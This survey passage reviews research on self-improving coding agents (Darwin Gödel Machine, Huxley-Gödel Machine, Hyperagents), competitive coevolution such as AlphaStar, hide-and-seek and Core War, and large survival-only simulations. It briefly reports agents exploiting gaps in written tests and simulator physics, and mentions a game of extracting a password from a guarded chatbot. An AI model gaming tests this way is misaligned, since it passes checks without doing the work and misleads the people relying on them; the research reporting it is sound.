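The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's score to estimate how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this estimate is poor. The correlation between an agent's own score and the best score its descendants later reached was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their alternative pools the results of an agent and all its descendants so far:

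estimate = tasks passed by the whole family / tasks attempted by the whole family

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tasks, and its two children passed 5 of 20 each. Agent B passed 24 of 60, and its two children passed 12 of 20 each. A's own score is higher, 50 per cent against 40. But including children, A's total is 40 of 100 tasks and B's is 48, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually modify B next. The choice is partly random, especially early in a run, when these totals are still small.

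This applies realised fitness to agents that also have a written score. As in Tierra, an agent's value depends on its descendants, but here the system counts the tasks they pass instead of the copies that survive. The pooled estimate correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even after the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.

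The method also separates testing from breeding, so it can stop testing a child that fails its first few tasks and spend the effort on an older agent instead.

| Method, after 800 task attempts | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

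The saving in processor time is large, though part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. The scores differ by only two tasks out of 60, with 34 (56.7 per cent) against 32 (53.3 per cent).

A longer run is better evidence that the agents improved. It used GPT-5 mini and 8,000 task attempts, and the score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified (the checked version that these systems use) rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The first agent in this run already scored higher than the 50.0 per cent that the original Darwin Gödel Machine run reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a subset of these tasks, which is another sign of how much a newer model contributes. On 207 tasks that were not used in the run, from a related benchmark, the evolved agent scored 40.1 per cent and its ancestor 34.8 per cent, a difference of 11 tasks. A leading human-designed agent using the same model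 scored 39.6 per cent, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

### An editable improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a programming task. An agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't get better at modifying itself in the same way. The step that proposes improvements is also fixed, and its designers wrote it for coding agents.

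*Hyperagents* removes this restriction by combining two parts in one editable program. One part performs the task, and the other modifies the program, including the instructions for making future modifications. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the archive and the method of choosing parents, and ran each version five times.

The median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, close to the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, although the system used no procedure written for coding. The differences were larger on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper.

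| Method | Paper decisions, unseen papers | Reward design, unseen goal |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the contrast. The first agent scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format, whereas random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score above zero. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning to format answers correctly. The advantage over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that an editable procedure can replace adaptation by hand, which saves human work.

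To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents in general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improvement procedure and let it produce new agents for 50 iterations, starting from the same task-solving part. The original procedure achieved a median gain of 0, and one that had evolved on paper decisions and reward design achieved 0.62. The evolved programs had acquired features such as a record of past scores and a written memory of the effects of earlier changes.

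This is the strongest evidence so far that selection can improve the process of improvement, though it concerns how fast agents improve more than the level they finally reach. After 200 iterations in which the procedure could keep changing, agents with the transferred start reached 0.64 and agents starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Here too, the first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. When the system started from a working grader that people had designed, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. That smaller gain is a better guide to what the method adds once the basic mistakes are gone.

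### Open-ended search on a fixed benchmark

Zhang, Hu and colleagues call their search open-ended because it can branch from any agent in the archive, including low-scoring ones. The comparison with always choosing the best agent suggests that this helps. But the archive only changes how the search proceeds. The goal is still a high score on a fixed list of tasks, and the rule for choosing parents even excludes an agent that solves all of them.

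Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Once benchmark scores reach 100 per cent, an observer who looks only at scores will see nothing new. One who reads the agents' code might keep finding new designs, but the scores would no longer show which designs were useful. The runs so far, of 80 or 200 iterations, are too short to show whether novelty continues.

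Making more of the system editable doesn't remove the limit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used self-editing agents to design optimisation methods, which search for the lowest value of a function. On most problems, a design's score is the fraction of the possible improvement it achieves, so the score can't exceed 1, and researchers must know the best possible answer to calculate it. The main experiments in *Hyperagents* likewise keep the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

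These systems are more accurately described as good optimisers that use ideas from open-ended search. They have produced more capable agents, and some of the gains carry over to tasks and models that were not used in selection. Both groups suggest extending the work by letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET did.

For software, that requires a way to check answers to tasks nobody has solved before. *Absolute Zero* gets its answers by running short programs, but checking a realistic repair to a large project requires tests that describe what the repaired software should do. If a language model writes those tests, agents can exploit whatever the tests leave out, as GenProg did with tests written by people. Competition is another kind of check. In Digital Red Queen, a 2026 experiment, language models write programs that fight one another, and a program passes if it beats its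 opponents.

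## Opponents as a changing test, 2017 to 2026

The rules of a competitive game decide who won, so the fitness function can be as short as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its author doesn't have to know how to play well.

Scoring only the outcome normally leads to the bootstrap problem, since a beginner loses every game against an expert. But two beginners playing each other each win about half their games, so a small improvement by either one changes its score. As both improve, each faces a harder opponent, so nobody has to design a curriculum for them.

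*Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) applied this idea to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best network known at the time, from 1969, used 60. At first Hillis scored the networks on a sample of test lists. After a few generations nearly all the networks could sort most of the lists, so their scores were nearly the same. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons.

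Hillis then let the tests evolve too. He added a second population, the "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 lists. A parasite scored a point for each of its lists that a network failed to sort, so when many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it spread. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, although Hillis had helped by starting every network with 32 comparisons common to most known solutions.

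Sorting also has an absolute check, because a network that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any list of sixteen values. Most games have no such check, so it can be hard to tell whether competing agents are improving.

### How competition fails

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) studied games in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Suppose each new agent in rock-paper-scissors trains only against the latest champion. If the first champion plays rock, the second will play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again, even though each champion always beats the one before it.

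A win rate also can't show whether both sides have improved. Two equal chess players score the same against each other whether they are beginners or masters. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) therefore distinguish between progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical), and all possible opponents (global). Researchers can estimate global progress by testing agents against opponents from separate runs.

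Competition also stops guiding evolution when one side always wins. *Caring versus Sharing*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, demonstrated this with two populations of 100-bit strings, where the string with more ones wins. A mutated bit became a 1 three times out of four in the favoured population and half the time in the other. In one run, the favoured strings began winning every contest. They all had the maximum score and their opponents all had zero, so selection could not favour any string over others in its own population. Both populations drifted back towards what mutation alone produces, about 75 ones and 50 ones. The favoured strings still won at those levels, so the deadlock lasted some 250 generations.

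Their remedy was to stop rewarding the favoured side for winning as often as possible. If a string wins x times as often as the best string in its population, its fitness is

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

With λ at 0.75, the best string gets a score of 0.89, while one that wins three-quarters as often gets the maximum of 1. In the same experiment, this setting kept the two sides competitive, and both ended up with more ones. Lower values of λ tended to leave both sides stuck at a mediocre level.

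### Playing against the past

The usual remedy for cycling is to keep earlier champions and test new agents against them. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that faces both rock and paper does best by playing paper, because scissors would lose to rock.

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared four ways of choosing opponents for simulated wheeled robots, with predators chasing prey around a small arena. One method draws opponents at random from all past champions, another removes champions that others outperform, and a third pools the champions of ten populations.

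The fourth, called Generalist, keeps no past champions. It maintains 80 agents on each side, trains copies of ten of them against ten opponents, and then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy replaces an existing agent only if it does better against all 80, which filters out changes that help only against the ten training opponents.

The table gives the average scores of each method's champions against the champions of all four methods. A predator's score is the fraction of the episode left when it catches the prey, and the prey's score is the fraction it survives.

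| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| All past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Past champions, with weaker ones removed | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Past champions of ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved steadily. Storing old opponents therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even Generalist's agents had blind spots. For example, one otherwise effective predator spun harmlessly in place when a particular prey moved back and forth.

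### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a much larger collection of opponents to train AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind (2019) compares the method to practising with friends. A good practice partner exposes a player's weaknesses and doesn't have to beat everyone else.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of 12 learning agents. Apart from some incentives to play like humans, all the agents were rewarded only for winning.

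- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat everyone. They played their own latest versions, past players from the whole league, and old opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The system regularly saved frozen copies of all 12 agents as new opponents and had almost 900 players after 44 days. It often reset the exploiters to their starting point so that they would look for new weaknesses.

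The probability that a main agent played a given past player was proportional to (1 − x) raised to a chosen power, where x is the agent's win rate against that player. With a power of 1, an agent that beats three past players in 100, 80 and 20 per cent of games plays them in 0, 20 and 80 per cent of these matches, so it wastes no games on the one it always beats. Exploiters and struggling main agents could instead use x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents. Rutherford and colleagues later used x(1 − x) to choose levels.

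Smaller experiments, with one map and one race, tested the parts of this design. Training only against the latest agents gave an Elo rating (a measure of strength based on wins and losses) of 1,519, nearly the same as the 1,540 from mixing in past opponents. But the agents forgot more, and their lowest win rate against any of their own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

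AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the official server. They played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. Its main agent later proved vulnerable to some uncommon counter-strategies.

AlphaStar learned from human games as well as from competition. It first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, and a penalty during later training discouraged it from departing too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units will play worse when it first tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Although winning was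 the right goal, rewarding it could therefore discourage an agent from learning new strategies.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide-and-seek, without human games to imitate. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, while the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had a head start, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. During training, the teams went through six strategies.

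1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. Some 75 million games later, seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. After another 10 million, hiders first moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and "surfing" it to the shelter.
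6. Hiders locked the spare boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The last two strategies depend on a quirk of the simulated physics, which lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. In surfing, an agent grips the box beneath it and carries the box along as it moves. Agents also found other flaws, and some hiders left the play area behind a shield of boxes.

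Part of the curriculum came from the variety of layouts. All six strategies appeared with random walls, but only four without walls, and only two when the researchers also fixed the team sizes, the boxes and the starting positions.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything general by training them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with agents starting from scratch and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

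| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock boxes in a hidden order | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the agents trained to explore |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower |

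The shelter result is the most informative, because these agents had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. On the building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory did improve. Agents from the sixth stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the game to reuse. A long series of strategies is therefore weak evidence of general ability.

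They also acknowledge that the game probably has no strategies beyond these six, the kind of limit that Bedau and colleagues had suspected in earlier artificial worlds.

### Digital Red Queen

In biology, the "Red Queen" hypothesis holds that species must keep evolving just to keep up with competitors that are also evolving. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. Unlike Tierra's creatures, which can write only to their own memory, a warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can kill an opponent by planting an instruction that crashes whatever executes it.

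Each battle awards as many points as there are warriors. The points are spread evenly over time and divided among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, each gets 0.5 points for the first half and the survivor gets 1 more for the second half, for a final score of 1.5 to 0.5. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving and by eliminating others quickly.

A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors. MAP-Elites kept the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of processes started. When the researchers instead let all warriors compete for a single place, the search produced clearly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

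In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people.

| Warriors | Human programs beaten | Beaten or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution, on average | 1.7% | – |
| Eight written without evolution, together | 22.1% | – |
| All evolved warriors, together | 89.1% | 96.3% (283 of 294) |
| One evolved warrior, on average | – | 27.9% |

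The evolved warriors were specialists, like POET's walkers. The collective result counts a human program if any evolved warrior beat or tied with it, and one of the evolved warriors had trained against that program, so the last row is a better measure of robustness.

In the second experiment, each round added an opponent. For each of 96 human programs, the system evolved a warrior to beat it, then another to beat both the program and the first warrior, and so on, with all the earlier champions in the same battle. The researchers then tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human programs that had not been used in their training. On average, the share that a champion beat or tied with rose over the rounds. One of the strongest, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80.1 per cent and tied with another 4.4 per cent.

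There were also 77 per cent fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which three champions each beat one of the others, when a warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

This is better evidence of robustness than the hide-and-seek strategies, because people wrote the test opponents independently of the training, but it only shows robustness within one game.

### Convergence and open-endedness

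The champions from different runs also became more alike in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human programs. The spread of these scores across the 96 runs shrank over the rounds, but the spread of the code did not. They compared this to convergent evolution, such as insects and mammals evolving eyes separately.

Convergence is good for robustness if it means that selection keeps finding a strategy that works against almost every opponent. It counts against open-endedness, because an observer who has studied the champions of some runs can better predict how the others will behave. Behaviour within each run also changed less from round to round. Keeping earlier opponents in the test to reduce cycling partly explains this slowdown. The second opponent makes up half of the opposition but the tenth only a tenth, so each new champion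 changes the test less than the one before.

The trend is too weak to show that novelty runs out. It did not appear in every run and was detectable only across many of them. The fitted curve also implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The measures are indirect as well, since two warriors can beat the same opponents by different methods, and programs with different text can do much the same thing.

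If competition tends towards one general strategy, a system meant to keep producing different strategies probably needs a separate rule to preserve them. In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tested several such rules in Car Tag, where a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile evader. A language model wrote the strategies for both sides as programs. One version was designed only to improve the current program on each side, and another only to produce new ones. A third added every program that the model judged to be new to an archive. Any other program replaced its nearest neighbour in the archive if it performed better.

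The third version had the highest average score on a measure that combines quality with variety. The novelty-only version explored widely but had trouble finding strong evaders. But in a tournament between the best programs of each version, the differences were not statistically significant. Even a control that received no results from the games produced strong pursuers, and Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned these methods from textbooks and public code. In a second game, which involved extracting a password from a guarded chatbot, the control did far worse than the versions that received results, so feedback seems to matter more when the model has learned fewer relevant methods in training.

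They measured variety from the text of the programs, but Digital Red Queen's warriors kept varied code while their behaviour converged. Sample chases do show pursuers and evaders moving in quite different ways, but nobody has tested whether this variety would last in a long contest. Digital Red Queen evolved one warrior at a time while its opponents stayed fixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve at once in a shared world, as competing organisms do.

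## Large populations selected only on survival, 2019 to 2026

Several simulations since 2019 do what Kumar and colleagues suggest and let many agents compete in a shared world. The agents are small neural networks that move around a map, gather resources and use some up with each action. In the purest versions, no rule scores the agents. An agent with enough resources can produce a mutated copy of itself, and one that runs out dies, so the only fitness is realised fitness, as in Tierra.

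Older worlds of this kind stopped producing anything new after an initial burst. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, gave small populations as one possible reason and suspected that the design of the worlds was also at fault. Most of these worlds held no more than a few thousand organisms, and the largest, in Avida, held about 12,000. Graphics processors can now simulate tens of thousands of agents at once, so researchers can test how much population size matters.

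### Rewarding survival, or leaving it to the world

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) modelled the world of *Neural MMO* on massively multiplayer online games, in which many people share one persistent map. Each agent starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water and loses one of each per step. It drinks beside water and eats on forest tiles, which then take 40 steps on average to grow back. Agents can also attack each other, and each point of damage transfers a point of food and water to the attacker.

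Neural MMO still scores agents, giving each a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, and reinforcement learning adjusts their networks to increase that reward. Agents have no offspring. When the number alive drops below a cap (at most 128 in the main experiments), the system adds a new agent controlled by one of up to eight shared networks. An agent's death therefore does not remove the network that controlled it.

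Staying alive is also a different goal from reproducing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward aligned with evolution only if maximising it also maximises the agent's evolutionary fitness. If each birth uses up energy that the parent needs, an agent rewarded only for staying alive would do best never to reproduce.

Suarez and colleagues compared agents from different runs by putting them together in one world. Agents trained in larger populations consistently outlived those trained in smaller ones. On a fixed map, larger populations also explored more, and separately trained networks settled in different regions. *Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) explains that agents can't outcompete others that share their network, so they look for areas with enough food for all of them. Suarez and colleagues call competition a "curriculum magnifier" because it amplifies the challenges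 a world already contains but can't replace them.

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed the reward and ran one world for a million steps without resetting it. Most evolutionary training restores the environment for each generation, so a population that eats all the food does not harm later generations. In this world, food grows back mainly next to other food, so overgrazing harms the agents' own offspring.

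An agent starts with 3 units of energy, which is also the maximum. It loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each item of food, so it needs an item every 40 steps to break even. It produces an offspring each time it has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps. It dies after 200 steps with its energy below a minimum, or at the age of 650 steps, so even a perfect forager can have at most four offspring. Reproduction therefore depends on a minimal criterion, as in Brant and Stanley's mazes.

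Up to 1,000 agents shared the map. Hamon and colleagues had to tune the settings to find a stable world, and even then the population collapsed in three of five runs. In the run they studied most closely, two strategies coexisted. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they passed, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. In an earlier, similar world where reproduction depended on a fitness score, a single strategy took over, although those agents also had simpler controllers.

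The researchers then tested 50 evolved agents one at a time in small "lab" worlds where food did not grow back. Nine ate less eagerly when food was plentiful, which would have kept a patch growing in the original world. When they allowed reproduction in the lab, the agents ate more on average, probably because newborns competed for the same food.

### The ecological game

For *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) built a much larger world, with over 60,000 agents on more than a million cells, which they call an "ecological game". Reinforcement learning usually defines a task by its possible states, the actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. An ecological game has no reward or any other way of ranking agents. Instead it has a population function, Γ(s), which lists the agents alive in state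 s and their parents. Comparing the lists from successive steps shows which agents were born and which died.

Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses some water and energy, and resting uses the least. Used energy disappears, and new energy grows slowly on biomass lying on the ground. The total amount of biomass never changes. A parent must gather enough extra biomass to build its child, and an agent that dies leaves its biomass where it died. Damage from ageing ensures that every agent dies eventually.

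At each step an agent chooses among nine actions: resting, turning left or right, stepping forward, attacking, eating one of the three resources, or reproducing. Its network has roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and no memory, so the agent can respond only to what it currently senses. A child receives its parent's weights with small random changes. Runs lasted up to two million steps, and the largest took 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor.

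### Mining the beach

The "Beach" world is part water and part dry land. Agents that wander inland often fail to find their way back and die of thirst, which moves biomass from the water to the land. In one population on a 256-by-256 map, nearly all the biomass was on land by step 125,000, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

Some populations escaped this by evolving agents that walked inland, ate and returned to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this "mining" and counted it whenever the biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran each condition four times, with and without a compass that told agents which way they were facing.

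| Map side, in cells | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In a further 192 Beach runs on the 128 and 512 maps, half of them without a compass, 135 populations died out. At any given time, the risk of extinction was about 25 times higher on the smaller map. Mining arose about six times as fast on the larger map, and about 35 times as fast with a compass.

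In these experiments, scale mostly made a behaviour more reliable. Populations with a compass sometimes mined even on the smallest map. Mining without a compass was the only behaviour limited to the largest map in the table, where it appeared in one of four runs.

To test whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues compared three sets of worlds with the same total area: 4 of 512 by 512 cells, 16 of 256 by 256, and 64 of 128 by 128. With a compass, mining emerged in all 4 of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out.

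This rules out simple averaging, but a large world may still succeed mainly because it gets more chances. Suppose a region of 128 by 128 cells has a 10 per cent chance of producing a miner. A 512-by-512 world contains 16 such regions, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent, and the miner's descendants can then spread everywhere. In 16 separate worlds, they can't spread from one world to another. Bejjani and colleagues also point to the larger number of mutations and to the longer time successful mutants take to spread across a large map, which keeps the population varied.

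Mining probably depends on a simple rule suited to the map. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and populations with a compass mined in all eight runs. Around a lake or a channel, no single direction works everywhere, and populations with a compass mined in five of eight runs. Across these four terrains, populations died out in 3 of 16 runs with a compass and 12 of 16 without.

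### Sight and attack

In an all-water world, Bejjani and colleagues compared blind agents with agents that could see a 7-by-7 square of cells. Both kinds had a compass and an attack that killed every agent in the 3-by-3 square in front of them.

| Map side, in cells | Population, sighted | Population, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
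| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Sight nearly tripled the average population on the largest map but raised it by less than a third on the smallest. Sighted agents moved less and ate more, and their results varied less from run to run. This is good evidence that they used their eyes to find food.

The evidence for hunting is weaker. On the smallest map, blind agents killed more per attack than sighted ones, and in one blind run on the 256 map, each attack killed more than one agent on average. Blind agents sometimes crowded together in corners, where even unaimed attacks hit someone. Sighted agents almost never formed such crowds but still killed about three agents for every four attacks, so their success is harder to explain by luck.

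### Genesis and the score it kept

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) evolved a population of 512 agents on a grid of reacting chemicals. The agents were initially scored on gathering energy, but Sharma reduced the score's weight to zero over the first 2,000 of 10,000 generations. Sharma counted evolution as sustained if at least 10 per cent of genetic changes were typically still present 500 generations later.

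Seven of twelve runs passed. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The test is also lenient, because a useless but harmless change can persist just as a useful one can. Bedau and colleagues ran copies of their worlds with random selection to correct for this, but the comparisons in Genesis include nothing equivalent.

In all seven runs, the complexity of the agents' behaviour, measured by how hard it is to compress, levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma then let agents alter their surroundings by releasing a long-lasting chemical. In ten control runs, agents paid the energy cost of releasing it but no chemical appeared. After 50,000 generations, complexity had not grown with or without the chemical, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally complex in both groups.

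The control is well designed, but the result may be less general than it looks. Sharma's companion paper, *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), doesn't include the released chemical in its list of what the agents can sense. If they couldn't detect it, selection was unlikely to produce a response to it. A later version with growing neural networks shows early signs of rising complexity, but only in a few short runs.

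Genesis probably did not remove the score completely either. It chooses survivors by Pareto dominance on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions, which amounts to a fitness function with three objectives. One of them, resource acquisition, closely resembles the score that Sharma had phased out. Genesis also imposes a cost on long genomes, which Sharma reasonably describes as a limit and not a fitness signal, because offspring over the limit are rejected and those far below it gain no advantage.

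The platform's archive adds another criterion by storing genomes with unusual behaviour, some of which the system puts back into the population whenever novelty falls too low. The system also thins out dominant lineages. This is a form of novelty search, since a written measure of difference affects which genomes get copied. Without the archive, more than 90 per cent of runs failed, compared with 42 per cent in the full system. Removing the mechanism that adjusts the limits to keep 70 to 90 per cent of agents viable had a similar effect. The seven successes therefore show that evolution can continue without a single overall score, but not that it can continue without any scoring.

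### The fitness function in the physics

The world built by Bejjani and colleagues has no ranking and no archive, but its rules determine which behaviour helps agents survive. The standard attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill any agent at once. When the researchers halved the damage, agents evolved to attack less often, killed fewer agents per attack, and spent more time moving and eating. One would expect reducing a reward for killing to have much the same effect. In another test, they lowered newborns' health from 5 points to 1 and halved the rate of healing, and agents again attacked less.

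Resources matter as much as combat. When biomass initially covered one cell in 16, surviving populations on the 256 map peaked at about 1,600 agents on average, compared with about 5,400 when it covered every second cell. Mining also emerged more consistently in the richer worlds, and fewer populations died out. Populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents converged on a similar size within 50,000 steps, because the world could feed only a limited number.

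Some survival rules reward particular behaviour quite directly, even without a score. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) simulates up to 10,000 "cells", each with its own neural network. A cell's hunger rises by 1 each step, and by another 10 if fewer than two of its neighbours are genetically similar to it. It dies when its hunger reaches 150. An isolated cell would normally starve in about 15 steps, however much energy it had stored, so the rule in effect heavily penalises living alone.

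Designers also change a world's rules to stop unwanted behavior, much as they revise scores. In Neural MMO, Suarez and colleagues made new agents immune to attack for 15 steps to prevent "spawn killing", in which players attack newcomers as soon as they appear. Yaeger had earlier changed PolyWorld's energy accounting after colonies of cannibals took over.

Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, evolved grazing agents with no fitness function, but chose the agents' world using an explicit score. A separate evolutionary search set the map, the energy costs and the thresholds for reproduction. It scored each candidate world by adding up the cubes of its agents' lifetimes, which favoured worlds where agents live long. One agent that lives 100 steps adds 1,000,000 to this score, while ten agents that live 10 steps each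 add only 10,000 in total. Sharma plans to select worlds in Genesis too, by having them reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain.

Taylor describes a longer-running version of this dispute. Thomas Miconi argued that even when creatures copy themselves, as Ray wanted, a programmer always has to design some part of reproduction in advance. The designer of a virtual world has to specify everything, including the physics and chemistry that biologists can take as given.

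The best reply is that a world's rules limit what agents can do without specifying what they should do. A score for distance walked encodes the designer's goal, whereas a rule that walking uses energy leaves open whether agents should walk at all. Hamon and colleagues' travellers and patch-keepers both satisfied the same energy rule.

Mining also supports this reply. Taylor had criticised Tierra and Avida because their organisms build copies "out of thin air", so no organism can become food for another. Bejjani and colleagues conserved biomass, so agents that got lost and died inland left a store of food there. No rule covers fetching this food. The opportunity arose from what earlier agents had done, and a fitness function written at the start would probably not have included it.

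Both sides are partly right, because the rules don't name a goal, but the researchers usually have one and keep adjusting the rules until something interesting survives. Choosing among worlds this way is a form of selection, even when nobody writes down the criterion. A designer who wants a particular ability therefore still faces the design problem, which may be harder than before because changing how much energy an action uses affects behaviour less predictably than changing a reward.

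A world's rules may be easier to get roughly right, though. In the tests by Bejjani and colleagues, mining emerged consistently even when energy grew on biomass at about a thirtieth of the standard rate. It also appeared in at least three of four runs across a thirteenfold range of mutation sizes. Populations with the smallest networks all died out on the 256 map, but survived and mined on the 512 map. Large worlds seem to tolerate poor design choices better than small ones, which is a practical reason to use them.

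### Evolved survivors beside trained agents

Agents in these worlds have evolved modest abilities. They find food, return to water, avoid crowds, leave a patch to regrow and attack at close range. Trained agents have faced more complicated demands in the same kind of world. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a competition in which teams had to forage, fight, choose equipment and trade. The agents of Bejjani and colleagues could not have evolved to trade because none of their nine actions allows it.

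Ge and Cheng made the most direct comparison. In the same world, they trained networks by evolution alone, by evolution for one part and reinforcement learning for the other, and by reinforcement learning throughout. All three versions kept reproduction and selection. With the smaller of two network designs, evolution alone averaged about 150,000 on a score for lifespan, offspring and energy, compared with 335,000 for the mixed version and 299,000 for reinforcement learning throughout.

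The researchers then froze the networks and had them compete in pairs for space on the map. The small networks developed by evolution alone won 11 of 15 comparisons, more than any other type, but the large ones won only 2. Each type had three training runs, and only 4 of the 15 pairings gave the same winner in all three. The experiment can't establish which method is better, but it shows that a high individual score was a poor guide to which population would take over.

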